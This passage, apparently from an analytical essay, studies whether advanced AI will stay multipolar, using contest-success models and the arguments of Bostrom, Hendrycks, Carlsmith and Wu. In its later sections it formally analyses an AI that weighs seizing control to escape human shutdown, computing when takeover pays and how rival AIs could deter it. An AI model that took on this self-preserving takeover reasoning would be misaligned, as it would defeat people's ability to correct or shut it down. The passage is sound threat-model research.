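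The effect of a narrow lead depends on m, which these gaps do not measure, so they do not show that AI will remain multipolar, with several independent powers. A side with a 5 per cent lead in fighting effort has a 51 per cent chance of winning at m = 0.5, 62 per cent at m = 10 and 92 per cent at m = 50.

The gap has stayed narrow for some time, but this is only weak evidence of a stable balance, because the early rounds of a slow collapse would look the same. Today's developers also compete for customers under laws that stop them from seizing one another's data centres. Their relative positions reflect investment, hiring and copying, which don't show what would happen if they fought.

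Researchers could get better evidence on m by running contests in which they vary each side's effort. For example, they might give two teams of AI agents different amounts of computing power, have them attack and defend the same kind of network many times, and measure how each team's odds of winning change. The result would apply only to that kind of network and to that year's models.

### One agency or many

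Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that a singleton will eventually form. People have organised themselves on an ever larger scale, from bands to nation states and international bodies, and better surveillance could make a world order permanent. A singleton could prevent arms races and other failures of coordination, but if it turned out badly, nobody outside it could correct it.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom added an argument about AI. A project that got far enough ahead would have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world. As Wu summarises the argument, an AI with this lead would have fewer of the doubts and internal conflicts that might stop a human organisation from using it, and would be better at keeping secrets. Rivals that learned of its methods would still need time to adopt them.

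Wu replies that each step might fail. The leader's progress may slow while others catch up, and turning a discovery into a weapon takes time. Physicists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first bomb test came in 1945. Rivals also need only enough power to resist, which usually takes less time to acquire than the power to conquer.

This last point is Wu's best, although it assumes that defence is easier than attack, which may not be true for software. Wu's other historical example, that the United States did not dominate the world when only it had nuclear weapons, is weaker. The United States may have been unable or unwilling to do so, and Bostrom argues that an AI might be more willing.

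Hendrycks proposes a way to preserve many agents, which he calls an AI Leviathan. Cooperating AIs and people would join forces against any agent that tried to dominate the others. The idea comes from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that human groups restrain would-be tyrants in this way. Hendrycks warns that a Leviathan is useless if one agent is stronger than all the others combined. In the simplest model with m above 1, an alliance also stops deterring a conqueror at that point.

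How soon that happens depends on how unequal the agents are. If the next three agents have a half, a third and a quarter of the leader's power, they are together stronger than the leader. But if power falls off faster, to a quarter, a ninth, a sixteenth and so on, the leader is stronger than all its rivals combined, however many there are.

A Leviathan strong enough to restrain any AI could also turn against people. Hendrycks therefore wants people to remain part of it, but admits that they may have little to offer advanced AIs in return. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) relies on human institutions instead, such as competition law, continuous monitoring and agreed warning signs that would prompt a redistribution of power before an imbalance became permanent. In Hirshleifer's model, if sm = 1.2, a 10 per cent lead grows to about 12 per cent in one round, so the institutions would have to take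 back at least a sixth of the lead each round to stop it from growing. They would also need enough power to do this to the strongest agent.

A lasting balance among AIs would not necessarily be good for people. Carlsmith describes a world in which many misaligned systems, those that seek power in ways their designers did not intend, compete and cooperate with one another while people have no say. He points out that no single person or institution rules the world today, yet chimpanzees are still powerless. Wu is more hopeful and suggests that some AIs might protect people to stop a rival from gaining by destroying them.

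### One AI with a reason to seize power

Saklakov (2026) conjectures in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* that even if most AI agents were content with their share, one that was not might be enough to upset the group. The conjecture extends a model with one AI and one human authority, which Saklakov analyses formally.

In that model, the AI receives a reward of 1 in each period, values each period at γ times the one before, and faces a probability p that people will permanently shut it down. It can instead pay a cost C to seize control, which always works and removes the risk. Its gain from doing so is

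Δ = γ/(1 − γ) − C − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

With γ = 0.99 and p = 1 per cent, staying cooperative is worth about 50 to the AI, and seizing control is worth 99 minus the cost, C. The difference, Δ, is about 48 if C = 1, so the AI takes over, and about −1 if C = 50, so it does not. With C = 1, it would take over even if the risk of a shutdown were only about one in 4,850 per period.

Saklakov argues that peace is impossible if Δ is zero or more, because people who foresee a takeover will try to shut the AI down first. This is right when Δ is positive, but at exactly zero the AI is indifferent, so cooperation and trust can still be an equilibrium. Saklakov also conjectures that if any one of several AIs has a Δ of at least zero, it could start an arms race or a conflict that draws in the others, but leaves the analysis of several AIs to future work.

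Hirshleifer's anarchy looks like a counterexample, because all of its members have a reason to take resources from the others, yet the balance lasts as long as m is below 1 and they can all live on what they have.

Saklakov's AI always succeeds when it attempts a takeover, but a group of rivals could prevent that. Suppose a failed attempt leads to a shutdown. With γ = 0.99, p = 1 per cent and C = 1, the AI needs about a 52 per cent chance of success before a takeover is worthwhile. If it is one of ten equally strong AIs and the other nine unite against it, the ratio form gives it a 25 per cent chance at m = 0.5 and about 1 per cent at m = 2. In both cases it does better to cooperate.

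This holds if the AI wants only to be safe from shutdown. If victory also brought it the resources of the other nine, the prize would be ten times as large. A 25 per cent chance of winning would then have a net value of about 246, far more than the 50 from cooperating. The chance at m = 2 would be worth only about 11. Indecisive fighting protects Hirshleifer's balance, but here it would tempt a lone AI to gamble on taking everything.

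*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) makes a related point without a contest model. Power is useful for many goals, but that predicts little about how an AI will behave in a multipolar world where seeking power is risky and absolute power is out of reach. It predicts much more if the AI has a good chance of absolute power. So for Saklakov's conjecture, too, how much power an attempt can win may matter more than whether some AI wants more of it. A group with m below 1 can tolerate members who keep trying if each attempt can win only a little, but a single AI willing to take the risk may be enough to end the anarchy if one attempt can win everything.
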